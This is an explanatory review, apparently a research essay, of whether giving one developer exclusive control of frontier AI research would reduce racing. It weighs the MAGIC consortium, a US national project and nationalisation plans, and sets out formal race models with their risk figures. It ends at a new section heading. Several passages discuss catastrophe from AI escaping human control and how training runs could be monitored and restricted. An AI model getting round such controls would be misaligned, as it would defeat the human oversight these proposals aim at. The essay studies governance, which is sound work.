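# Would exclusive control of frontier AI research by one developer reduce racing?

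## The claim, its parts and the proposals behind it

Frontier AI research is work meant to produce AI systems more capable than any that exist. Several companies do it at the same time, and each knows that a slower developer may lose customers, staff and investors to a faster one. A developer is racing when it works faster, or with less safety effort, than it would if no rival could build such a system first. Safety effort is the time, staff and computing power a developer spends on making systems safe instead of more capable.

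Rivalry of this kind is normal in business, and buyers usually gain from it. In AI, the worry is that the prize (the commercial, military or political gain for whoever arrives first) goes to one developer, while an unsafe system could harm everybody. When one developer's speed adds to the risk of catastrophe, the part of that risk that falls on others is a hazard externality, and the developer has little selfish reason to take it into account. The worry grew in the autumn of 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that AI was speeding up the companies' own research. Some observers concluded that a system able to train a more powerful successor by itself could arrive as early as the summer of 2027.

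One proposed remedy is exclusivity, under which a single organisation, the sole developer, does all frontier AI research. The argument for it is that a developer without rivals has no reason to hurry. The main alternative is a common rule, a speed limit that binds every developer but still allows for several of them. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared such a rule to the yellow flag in a motor race, when every driver slows down behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. His examples were a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release and a standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. No formal agreement to slow down existed when he wrote in August. A case for exclusivity therefore has to show that it would be better than both the present race and whatever a common rule could achieve.

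The leading developers are American. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with dozens of Chinese companies also building competitive models. In mid-November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's best model below them. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put Astra first on a different test. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the best open-weight model, meaning a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) placed it about three months behind the best public model.

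### Five links

The short argument for exclusivity skips several steps. For a sole developer to make frontier research safer at an acceptable cost, five things have to hold:

1. Fewer rivals mean less pressure. This fails if the developer hurries for reasons of its own, such as revenue, prestige or impatience for the benefits.
2. The relieved pressure is spent on safety. A developer with a spare year can use it for testing, but also for a bigger model.
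3. Outsiders stay out. Defection, which means secretly or openly doing frontier research that one has agreed, or been ordered, not to do, would bring the rivals back.
4. The contest does not reappear elsewhere. Companies may race to win the exclusive position before anyone awards it, states may race each other, and teams inside the sole developer may compete for computing power and credit.
5. The gain is worth the power it concentrates. Power concentration means that a few people gain control over others that no rival, court or electorate can check.

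The harm depends on which step fails. If outsiders enter the field, the risk of racing returns to roughly what it was before, perhaps with less knowledge of who is building what. The outcome is worse if the developer uses its spare year to build a bigger model, because much of the risk remains and one organisation also holds great power.

No single body of evidence tests the whole chain. Formal models of races can isolate how the number of rivals affects speed and safety effort, and the versions that allow entry and cheating also cover exclusion and the race for the award. Experiments and data from other industries show whether competition makes people and firms careless, which is evidence about pressure and what developers do when it eases. Earlier attempts at exclusive research, such as the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, provide evidence about exclusion and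 contests between states. The record of AI companies comes closest to showing directly what developers do when they are ahead. Analyses of enforcement address whether outsiders would stay out, and studies of how a sole developer would govern itself address power and safety.

### Who would be alone, and what would keep it alone

A sole developer could be a company, a national project or an international consortium, and the form determines which rivalries would end. A company with an exclusive national licence would have no domestic competitors but would still face foreign ones. A national project, whether a state agency or a merger of private laboratories under state direction, would also end competition between domestic companies but not between states, and it would give a government direct control of the technology. A consortium could in principle end both kinds of competition, if nearly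 every capable state joined and members stayed despite distrusting one another.

A developer could have exclusive control because the law forbids everyone else to do frontier AI research, or because it has a large lead over its rivals. Enforcing a statute or treaty requires inspectors, chip controls and penalties. A lead, measured in months, requires none of these, but it excludes rivals only if it is long enough that they give up. A developer has to win a race to get such a lead, so this kind of exclusivity comes too late to reduce the racing that produced it.

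No developer was close to an unbeatable lead in late 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. Both companies have released stronger models since. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and by 14 months at most.

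These figures are less reliable than they look. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved its own index to a new set of mostly private tasks in October, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. All such measures also count only public releases. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the real leads could be longer, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

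### The Multinational AGI Consortium

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) sets out the clearest design for a sole developer created by treaty. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but usually means a system that can do most economically valuable work better than people. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

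Their argument starts from oversight rather than racing. They argue that auditing a finished system is too late because a model can acquire dangerous abilities during training, so someone has to monitor the training and be able to stop it. From this they conclude that there should be a single facility and a moratorium on everyone else. Competition enters the argument through what they call a safety tax. More computing power and a direct internet connection make a system more capable and easier to sell, so in a competitive market, they argue, the unsafe systems win.

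The prohibition would cover any training run outside MAGIC that used more than a set amount of computing power. Member states would require cloud companies, which already track the size of training runs, to block any above the limit. They would also verify one another's enforcement. In the longer term, they would monitor specialised chips, for example through a directory of who holds them, and would deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to states that stayed outside or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, would still be allowed.

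Researchers inside the facility would do compartmentalized work on machines cut off from outside networks. They would undergo background checks and monitoring, and could be imprisoned for leaks. They would first try to build models no more capable than existing ones but provably safe. If that succeeded, they would expand the models' abilities slowly. If it failed, they would stop building and wait for new evidence. Early work would concentrate on narrow scientific problems, such as those in medicine, and all member states would share the results.

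Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Computing power is a good proxy for capability only while algorithms improve slowly, and the threshold would have to fall as capable models need less computing power to train. The ban would then cover more and smaller organisations every year, making exclusion harder as it became more important. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that a diversity of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one centralised body, and they would accept a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would recover some of the diversity but also create internal teams that could start competing.

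The largest gap in the consortium proposal, a deliberate one, is whether states would agree to it and what laws would enforce it. It includes only a sketch in which the United States and a few other countries adopt national moratoria that later grow into a treaty. Its precedents support it only in part. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but industry had a substitute to move to. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, is cited as evidence that a state can keep a very large effort secret, but that is different from persuading other states not to have such an effort. There is also little about who would direct the consortium and who could overrule its director, questions that the philosopher William MacAskill takes up in a later design for an international project.

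A moratorium has become harder to make effective since 2023, when the proposal was to start from models at the level of GPT-4, then the largest in use. By November 2026, according to Raschka's count, anyone could download a model that matched what Anthropic had been selling 64 days earlier. A moratorium on new training runs would leave that model available.

Some people who want a cap on training runs think exempting MAGIC ruins the plan. They say a cap is needed because nobody knows how to build AGI safely. If the danger is that a system escapes human control, it does not matter whether the builders work for OpenAI, an army or an international body, and guards and locked doors will not help. If the threshold is low enough that crossing it is surely harmless, states will want to cross it for their own important projects, but if it is too high for anyone to be sure, crossing it is unsafe for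 MAGIC too. They also argue that people can accept a ban with no exceptions, but that "too dangerous for you, so we will do it" is much harder to defend to the states that have to obey.

MAGIC's defenders can reply that its mandate is to go slowly. The consortium would be safer because it could stop, whereas a company with competitors a few weeks behind cannot. On this reading, the exemption lets MAGIC advance only as far as it can prove safety. The strength of this reply depends on whether MAGIC would obey that limit. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that substantial evidence for safer designs is lacking. If the proofs never come, a MAGIC that kept to its mandate would build nothing beyond the existing level, and the exemption would make no practical difference. The two sides therefore disagree less about the technology than about whether a body with the world's best researchers, the largest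 computers and member states waiting for medical breakthroughs would really pause for years. This is the second link of the chain, since removing rivals makes such a pause possible but does not ensure it.

### One American project

American versions of the idea usually invoke the Manhattan Project. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, raised it at a conference in Washington when he chaired the Senate intelligence committee. He asked whether merging OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and perhaps Amazon would serve national security, and observed that the country had not had "three Manhattan Projects, we had one". This was only a remark, and his later legislation takes a different approach. According to Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), his Secure AI Development Act would require secure testing of the most advanced models before deployment, a rule that would apply to all their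 developers. *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (Senator Mark Warner's office, 2026) lists promoting competition among the priorities of his wider programme.

The fullest account of a single national effort is *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. It forecasts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In this forecast, the leading laboratories merge "voluntarily" (the chapter's quotation marks), Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure location. The government would not have to own the project outright. Aschenbrenner thinks it more likely that the government would have a relationship with the laboratories like the Defense Department's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form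 a joint venture with them and cloud companies. He calls his main claim descriptive rather than normative, but he also argues at length that no other option is sane.

Most of that argument concerns espionage and command. In his view, private companies cannot keep their models from Chinese intelligence, and no chief executive should control what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. He treats racing as a safety problem, because competition could push every laboratory to hurry through the period in which AI improves itself, and some would neglect safety altogether. A country that was ahead might want to use part of its lead to solve safety problems. A merged project could decide to do this by itself, while separate companies would first have to agree to do it together.

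Yet Aschenbrenner also wants the project to beat authoritarian powers, and writes that whoever runs it will have to build AGI fast. In one of his examples, officials are considering a three-month delay because the safety measurements look ambiguous when they receive reports that China has stolen the model and is pressing ahead. They are under pressure to hurry even though American companies are no longer competing with each other. He argues that a clear American lead would provide breathing room, so the plan relies on a merger to remove domestic rivals and a lead to hold off foreign ones.

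A national project may move faster than today's companies even without competitive pressure, because the federal government can outspend any of them. Sceptics of a merger who worry about catastrophic risk have made this point, and have added that officials know and care less about such risks than the leading companies do. Defenders answer that the project would hire the companies' staff, and that governments have more reason than companies to care about harm to the public.

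Two years on, the forecast was unresolved. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found no merger, no trillions from Congress and no use of the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over industry, for such a project by late May 2026. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) leaves the prediction open because the deadline has not passed. It marks as wrong a supporting prediction that open-weight models would fade and leave America with a durable advantage. It argues that if a model close to the frontier becomes downloadable within months, locking down the laboratories delays others' access to the capability but does not prevent it. That is a serious problem for a project that depends on a lead.

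Others have continued to discuss the idea. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". The paper also argues that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated the leading American laboratories. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* criticises the lack of central direction in the American race towards AGI. But Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020, funded several manufacturers at once, so a government following its model could direct and pay for competition between developers without ending it.

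### Public ownership is a different proposal

In 2026 "nationalisation" became common in American arguments about AI, but much of what the word covers would leave the number of frontier developers unchanged. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats it as a matter of control more than ownership: who holds a model, who may use it and who decides on its release. The article was prompted by the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's refusal to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Possible measures range from reporting duties and early government access to formal seizure. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, but The Cairo Review reads this as contingency planning and judged in June that the United States was not close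 to formal nationalisation. It expected China, too, to steer its many companies without absorbing them, since a takeover could drive away the researchers and weaken the competition that make them useful.

The proposals for public shareholdings are about money and accountability. President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). The appeal was that Americans would profit (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. Three companies could still race if the public owned half of each. A shareholder with that much of each could perhaps order all of them to slow down together, but that would be a common rule for several companies, and none of these plans aims at that. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*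 (Ackerman, 2026) argues from the technology's danger rather than its profits, but it too objects to who holds the technology, which it describes as a handful of oligarchs whom nobody should trust with a weapon of mass destruction.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders come nearer to consolidation in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They would turn the two companies into public agencies, with research organized like the national laboratories and computing run like a water or power utility. Scientific cooperation would replace what they call "perpetually dueling training runs", and the state would set the scale of training by its cost and public benefit. Their proposal partly resembles the claim that fewer rivals mean less pressure, though they are concerned more with waste and the environment than with catastrophe. But they would allow private laboratories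 to remain, and their proposal leaves out Google, one of the three leaders. Their condition for nationalization is also unmet, since the market has not rejected Anthropic so far. Hashim and colleagues reported that the company went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion.

Adam Thierer opposes all of these plans, from equity stakes to full state ownership, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that competition between firms shows which ideas work, and that government control would replace that process with political choice and make the industry stagnate. Advocates of a sole developer might accept much of this description. They also think competition drives the technology forward, but for frontier research they regard the slowdown Thierer fears as the benefit.

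## Formal models of how the number of developers affects speed and risk

Formal models are well suited to studying the first two steps of the argument for exclusivity, which concern the pressure from rivals and what a developer does once that pressure eases. Their weakness is that the results depend heavily on the goals the modeller assumes a developer has.

### Teams that give up safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) was the first widely cited mathematical model of AI races. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability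 s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own system works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. The variable e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and one team considers lowering its safety level s by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e, where s is the chance that the system works and e, the enmity, is how much the team prefers its own success to a rival's. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en), and if that number is above 1, teams choose total safety. With µ and e both at 1, two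 teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. Halving the enmity makes two teams perfectly safe, but five teams still run a 60 percent risk.

A lone team wins whatever its score. Cutting safety by ε gains it nothing and adds ε to the risk of disaster, so its best choice is s = 1 and the risk is zero. (The formula above does not apply when n = 1, because the term ε/µ assumes a rival to overtake.) This result follows because the model gives a team no investors, no deadline and no impatience for the benefits, and precautions can hurt a team only by lowering its rank. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman thus built the first link into their assumptions, and their result cannot show whether a real developer would hurry for reasons of its own.

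Risk is higher when every team can see every other team's capability. The strongest team then always wins, and it cuts its precautions just enough that the runner-up does not find it worthwhile to undercut them. Its safety level is the capability gap between the two divided by e. With µ and e at 1, the risk is 67 percent for two teams, compared with 50 percent under ignorance. It rises to 83 percent for five teams, because the expected gap between the top two shrinks as teams are added. But a leader whose gap is at least e takes every precaution even though it has rivals, so in this model a large enough visible lead has the same effect on safety as exclusive control.

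More teams can be safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability. The weak teams then take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the published formula gives a risk of 3.0 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that encouraging groups to merge was the most useful way to change the number of teams, and that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations.

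### The same resources split among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) fixes the industry's total resources and varies only the number of firms that share them, so adding firms does not add researchers or machines. Each firm divides its share between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows arrival. As the number of firms grows, more of the same total goes to speed, and the risk rises.

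A firm that moves money from safety to speed raises its own chance of winning the prize by lowering its rivals' chances, while the extra danger falls on all of them. A firm with no rivals cannot gain in this way. Merging firms could therefore make an industry slower and safer even if the industry kept all its chips.

Their second result is a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they race even though achieving it has negative expected value. Harris School of Public Policy (2026) quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well join in and "hope to be the one that wins". As an invented example, suppose each firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the winner would gain 40 if none occurred. If one of three firms stays out, the other two run a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, and the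 absent firm expects to lose 30. If it joins, the risk rises to 32 percent, but it has a one-in-three chance of winning, so it expects to lose about 23. Joining is therefore better than staying out, although even a firm that was sure to win would expect to lose about 5. A firm without rivals would decline that bet, because nobody would build the system if the firm stayed out.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap, a "suicide region" in which competitive pressure makes firms invest and deploy as fast as possible despite an expected loss. It suggests keeping the firms and using well-designed private liability, which would deter them from deploying unsafe systems.

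This is probably the best theoretical argument for having fewer developers, but it does not show that there should be only one. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that the project began with the question of whether there should be one firm or many, then grew into a broader study of incentives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation, resource regulation, commitment devices and cautious public entry can each improve welfare in some environments. Public entry adds a developer, but a government project that puts safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. If so, who enters matters as well as how many.

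Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses when the number of firms passes the critical size. With few firms, extra resources may make development safer because each firm can invest in safety as well as speed. Dziuda therefore favours policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. For a sole developer, this would be a reason not to restrict its computing power.

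### The value of a month's delay

The most detailed numbers come from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026) by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. Gan models a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each lab has growing computing power and decides what fraction to use for research on stronger models. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

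The starting scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, three labs each put half of their computing power into capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. The 75 percent is an input that the AI Futures Project chose for a worked example, and Gan fitted the rest of the model to it.

The formal model represents catastrophe as a hazard, the chance per month that it happens if it has not happened yet. Hazards add up, and a cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), where e is here the base of natural logarithms. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39. The cumulative hazard grows with each month that a powerful AI model is in use and with each step up in capability from training a stronger one.

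Slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also means people live with each dangerous model for longer. In the scenario, a year of safety work cuts the danger of every later model to about 36 percent of what it would have been. The paper calls the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month the value of a month. At the racing speed this value is 0.083, so one more month would lower a 75 percent risk to about 73 percent.

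In this model, delay helps only if safety research produces knowledge. Otherwise, delay would just add exposure, and neither competing labs nor a common rule would slow development. Nobody has measured how productive such research is in the model's units.

### Why a racing lab refuses the month

A lab accepts a month's delay only if the month removes enough hazard. The required amount is its hurdle, which has three sources.

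The simplest factor is impatience. Gan assumes that a lab discounts future gains at r = 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year. If nothing else mattered, the lab would accept each month of delay that lowered cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percent.

The hazard externality also discourages labs from slowing down. If one of N labs slows down, the industry's hazard falls by only 1/N as much as it would if all of them did. That lab bears all the losses from its own delay, while its rivals benefit from the extra safety without delaying. It therefore requires N times as much hazard reduction per month before it will slow down, which raises the hurdle from r to Nr.

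The contest for the prize adds the most. A month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ. With κ at 0.075, a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5, and a lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55 percent instead of a third. Write Π for the prize and B for the value each surviving lab has whether or not it wins. Adding the contest gives the full hurdle:

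Nr + κ(N−1)Π/(Π+NB)

If the prize is worth three times B, the first and second terms for two labs are 0.5 and 4.5 percent, which total 5.0 percent a month. For three labs they are 0.75 and 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent in total, and for four they are 1.0 and 9.6 percent, or 10.6 percent in total. The (N−1) in the second term is the number of rivals from whom a lab can take the prize.

For a single lab, N−1 is zero, so the contest disappears and the hurdle is r, or 0.25 percent. Gan derives the same hurdle for a common rule, under which all labs slow together, no lab's odds change and the full reduction in hazard counts. This implies that a sole developer would choose the same speed as several labs under the best common rule. The one-lab case is a straightforward extension of the paper's game, which is defined for two or more labs.

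### From five labs to one

The table gives Gan's results for the 75 percent scenario. The one-lab row is the extension just described, and the five-lab hurdle comes from the same formula.

| Who develops | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for capability research (%) | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five racing labs | 12.5 | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |
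| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| One lab (extension) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Several labs under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | – | 7.7 | 30 | 47 |

The outcome is the same with four labs as with five because in both cases the labs put the maximum 95 percent into research, leaving only the 5 percent reserved for safety. Going from two labs to one reduces risk the most, by 47 percentage points, compared with 22 for going from three to two. A programme that merged the American laboratories but left one serious competitor abroad would probably resemble the two-lab row more than the one-lab row, if the two sides wanted to be first as much as the labs in the model do.

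The bottom row shows the same difficulty, since the low figure of 6 percent requires almost six years of development instead of one and a half. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion paper about a single lab, includes a rival only as a limit on how late the lab may be. It sets this limit at one year because the AI Futures Project estimated that the closest foreign rival would need about that long to catch up if frontier development halted in the leading country. With at most a year of extra time, even perfectly coordinated labs run a 47 percent risk in the 75 percent scenario. By the same arithmetic, a sole national developer would do only slightly better than two racing labs unless it had a much longer lead or could restrain its foreign rivals.

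The companion paper also shows how much a lab can gain from a year by spending it differently. Under one rule, the lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the full-speed path a few months late. Because computing power has grown in the meantime, the lab needs a smaller fraction of it to keep the original pace. If the lab also puts all the spare computing power into safety, the remaining risk is 8 percent, even if safety research is less productive than the scenario assumes. This version gives up 13 percent of the value of customer services over five years. A sole developer could follow such a plan without losing customers to competitors, but in the single-lab model the regulator imposes the rule, and nothing makes the lab choose it.

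The main model has this gap too, because safety effort never changes. The sole developer in the table is safer only because it moves more slowly, so the second link of the argument, that a developer under less pressure puts more effort into safety, remains untested. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which also models a single lab, finds that moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early in the takeoff period, cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any capability. A good part of the risk in the scenario therefore depends on how a lab uses its computing power rather than on how fast it goes.

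### How far the numbers depend on the inputs

Gan chose the contest parameter κ so that three racing labs would put half of their computing power into research, as the scenario requires, rather than estimating it from market data. The model therefore shows how strongly labs would have to care about arriving first for rivalry to explain the assumed speed, but it does not test whether today's labs race for a prize. If the contest were half as decisive, three labs would take 29.4 months and run a 49 percent risk, while if it were twice as decisive, they would race at the limit and run an 81 percent risk.

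A lower starting risk shrinks the benefit of removing rivals without eliminating it. Gan repeats the exercise with a full-speed risk of 25 percent, which the forecasting group Samotsvety once gave as the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The hurdle under racing is about 7 times the hurdle under the common rule, instead of 33 times. The calibration fails if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, and surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent. At those levels, no value of κ reproduces the assumed speed, because impatience and the hazard externality already push the labs past it. Labs would then hurry for reasons that have little to do with winning a prize before their rivals.

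It also matters which of the two competitive forces adds more risk, since removing one of them may be easier than abolishing all rivals. In the 75 percent scenario, a prize that no longer depended on arrival dates would cut the risk from 75 to 12 percent with three separate labs still at work, which is 91 percent of the reduction a common rule achieves. Labs that had credibly agreed to share the winnings would face roughly this situation. But the contest's share of the reduction depends on which force is removed first. If each lab first has to count all the hazard its own research adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The two forces multiply each other, so neither figure alone is the contest's true share. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the reduction in the high-risk scenario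 and 44 percent in the low-risk one.

The table assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab carries a fixed hazard instead, individual labs may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises with each additional lab from one to five in the calibrated cases. The assumed research share of 50 percent is also no longer an equilibrium if takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed. With κ kept at its original value, labs facing such a short takeoff race at the limit.

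### Haste and harm without a rival

A lone lab in this model is patient because it discounts at only 3 percent a year. If it discounted at 9 percent a year, its hurdle would be 0.75 percent a month and it would accept a 12 percent risk of catastrophe. At 33 percent a year, its hurdle would be 2.75 percent a month and it would accept a 33 percent risk. These figures extend the one-lab case by using the risks at the points where Gan's labs face the same hurdles. They suggest that a sole developer under pressure from creditors, or one whose director wanted to see the result before retiring, could lose a good part of the safety expected from exclusivity. The labs' payoffs exclude prestige and any revenue during the takeoff period.

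When the lone lab weighs a catastrophe, it also counts only the loss of its own future profits. The common rule in the table has the same defect, since it maximises the labs' joint payoff and leaves out non-shareholders who would die or lose their livelihoods. So 6 percent is the risk that would suit the industry, and there is no reason to think the public would choose the same number. Removing rivals eliminates the harm that developers do to one another's prospects, but not the harm to outsiders, which is the larger part of the hazard externality as most people would understand it.

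Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, showed that a monopolist releases a system at the best time for society only if two ratios are equal. The first is the harm that falls on others divided by the harm the firm pays for, and the second is the benefit that goes to customers divided by the firm's profit. If a firm pays for a tenth of the harm and keeps half of the benefits, its first ratio is 9 and its second is 1, so it releases too early even though it has no competitors. It would have to pay for half of the harm for its timing to be right, and no court could collect that sum after a catastrophe that also destroyed the firm.

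When Choi and colleagues add a second firm to their model, competition can produce either too much early release or too little. A strong advantage for the first mover can make both firms release early, even where together they would earn more by waiting. This is more likely when the two systems are similar, because a firm then knows that if its own system is safe, its rival's probably is too. But if the systems are very similar and private testing reveals little, each firm may prefer to let the other release first and learn from what happens. This second result is a useful exception to the rule that more rivals mean more haste, though the model allows a firm to withdraw an unsafe system after the first period, so it fits faulty products better than an AI that nobody can switch off.

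### Slowing down without removing anyone

Exclusivity and a well-enforced common rule give the same speed and risk in the table, so exclusivity has no advantage on incentives alone. A patient sole developer would choose the slow pace by itself, but labs under a common rule would each prefer to speed up again. At that pace a month's delay is worth 0.25 percent, and a racing lab with two rivals would need 8.3 percent to accept it. A common rule therefore requires monitoring the labs, while exclusivity requires monitoring outsiders who want to enter. Gan's model contains no entrants or foreign rivals, so it cannot show which task is harder.

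Restraint by one lab is a poor substitute for a common rule. If one of three labs cuts its research to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the improvement that a rule for all three would bring. The Harris School of Public Policy describes the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues more hopefully, saying that a firm that convincingly commits to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's version, the other labs' response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with what each lab keeps anyway, a little restraint by one lab makes the others speed up.

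Safety requirements also reduce risk less when there is no limit on speed. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies accepted safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. The accord doesn't change what a lab gains by arriving early, so in the model the race continues at the same pace. If every lab had to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would respond by shifting other computing power into research, and the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1 percent. The model doesn't represent how well the audits work.

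An alternative close to the opposite of exclusivity is for every lab to publish all its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so there would be no contest. Each lab's research would also move everybody's frontier, so each would weigh the whole shared danger against its own impatience. Gan proves that the labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. The proof assumes that publication is complete and immediate. A lab that delays publication by some months gains a head start of that length, and research that a lab keeps to itself restores the reason to hurry. Foreign developers would also read the findings, which may be a decisive objection for anyone whose main worry is keeping capable systems out of other hands.

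This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases the danger, but the two models involve different kinds of information. In theirs, teams learn how strong the others are, so a leader knows how little safety it can get away with. Labs that publish their findings pass some of that strength to their rivals. The timing also differs, because teams in the older model choose a safety level once and cannot react to what a rival does next.

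Two rivals that can react to each other may hold back without a merger, a regulator or an agreement. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety advances at a steady rate. There is no risk unless the stronger firm's capability exceeds the level that safety has reached. Above that level, both firms face a growing chance of a disaster that ends their profits for good. The paper compares racing with pacing, in which the firms advance no faster than safety does when they are level. Of these two patterns, only racing lasts if the danger is low and only pacing lasts if it is high. In a middle range, the firms may settle into either. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms also make pacing easier to sustain.

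This result seems almost the reverse of the trap in which firms race at an expected loss. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms choose once, and a firm that holds back cannot count on the others to follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm can see whether the other has paused and can resume if the other does, so a large shared danger gives both a reason to wait. The argument for a sole developer is therefore strongest if firms cannot observe one another or if they underestimate a large danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the true risk, but the leading companies publicly disagree about it, and a firm that thinks the risk is low would keep racing whatever its rival did.

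Observation is the weaker point in practice, because companies use models internally before they release them. When Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay before a firm's new capability becomes visible, pacing becomes harder to sustain. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival has any reason to respond.

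## Formal models of entry, cheating and the race to become the sole developer

The models discussed so far assume a fixed number of developers. In practice, a developer would have to win the exclusive position, and outsiders might try to enter in secret. A sole developer would consider both facts when choosing its speed. For decades, lawyers and economists have debated a similar problem in patent law, which also gives one party an exclusive right to develop a technology.

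### Exclusive claims on a line of research

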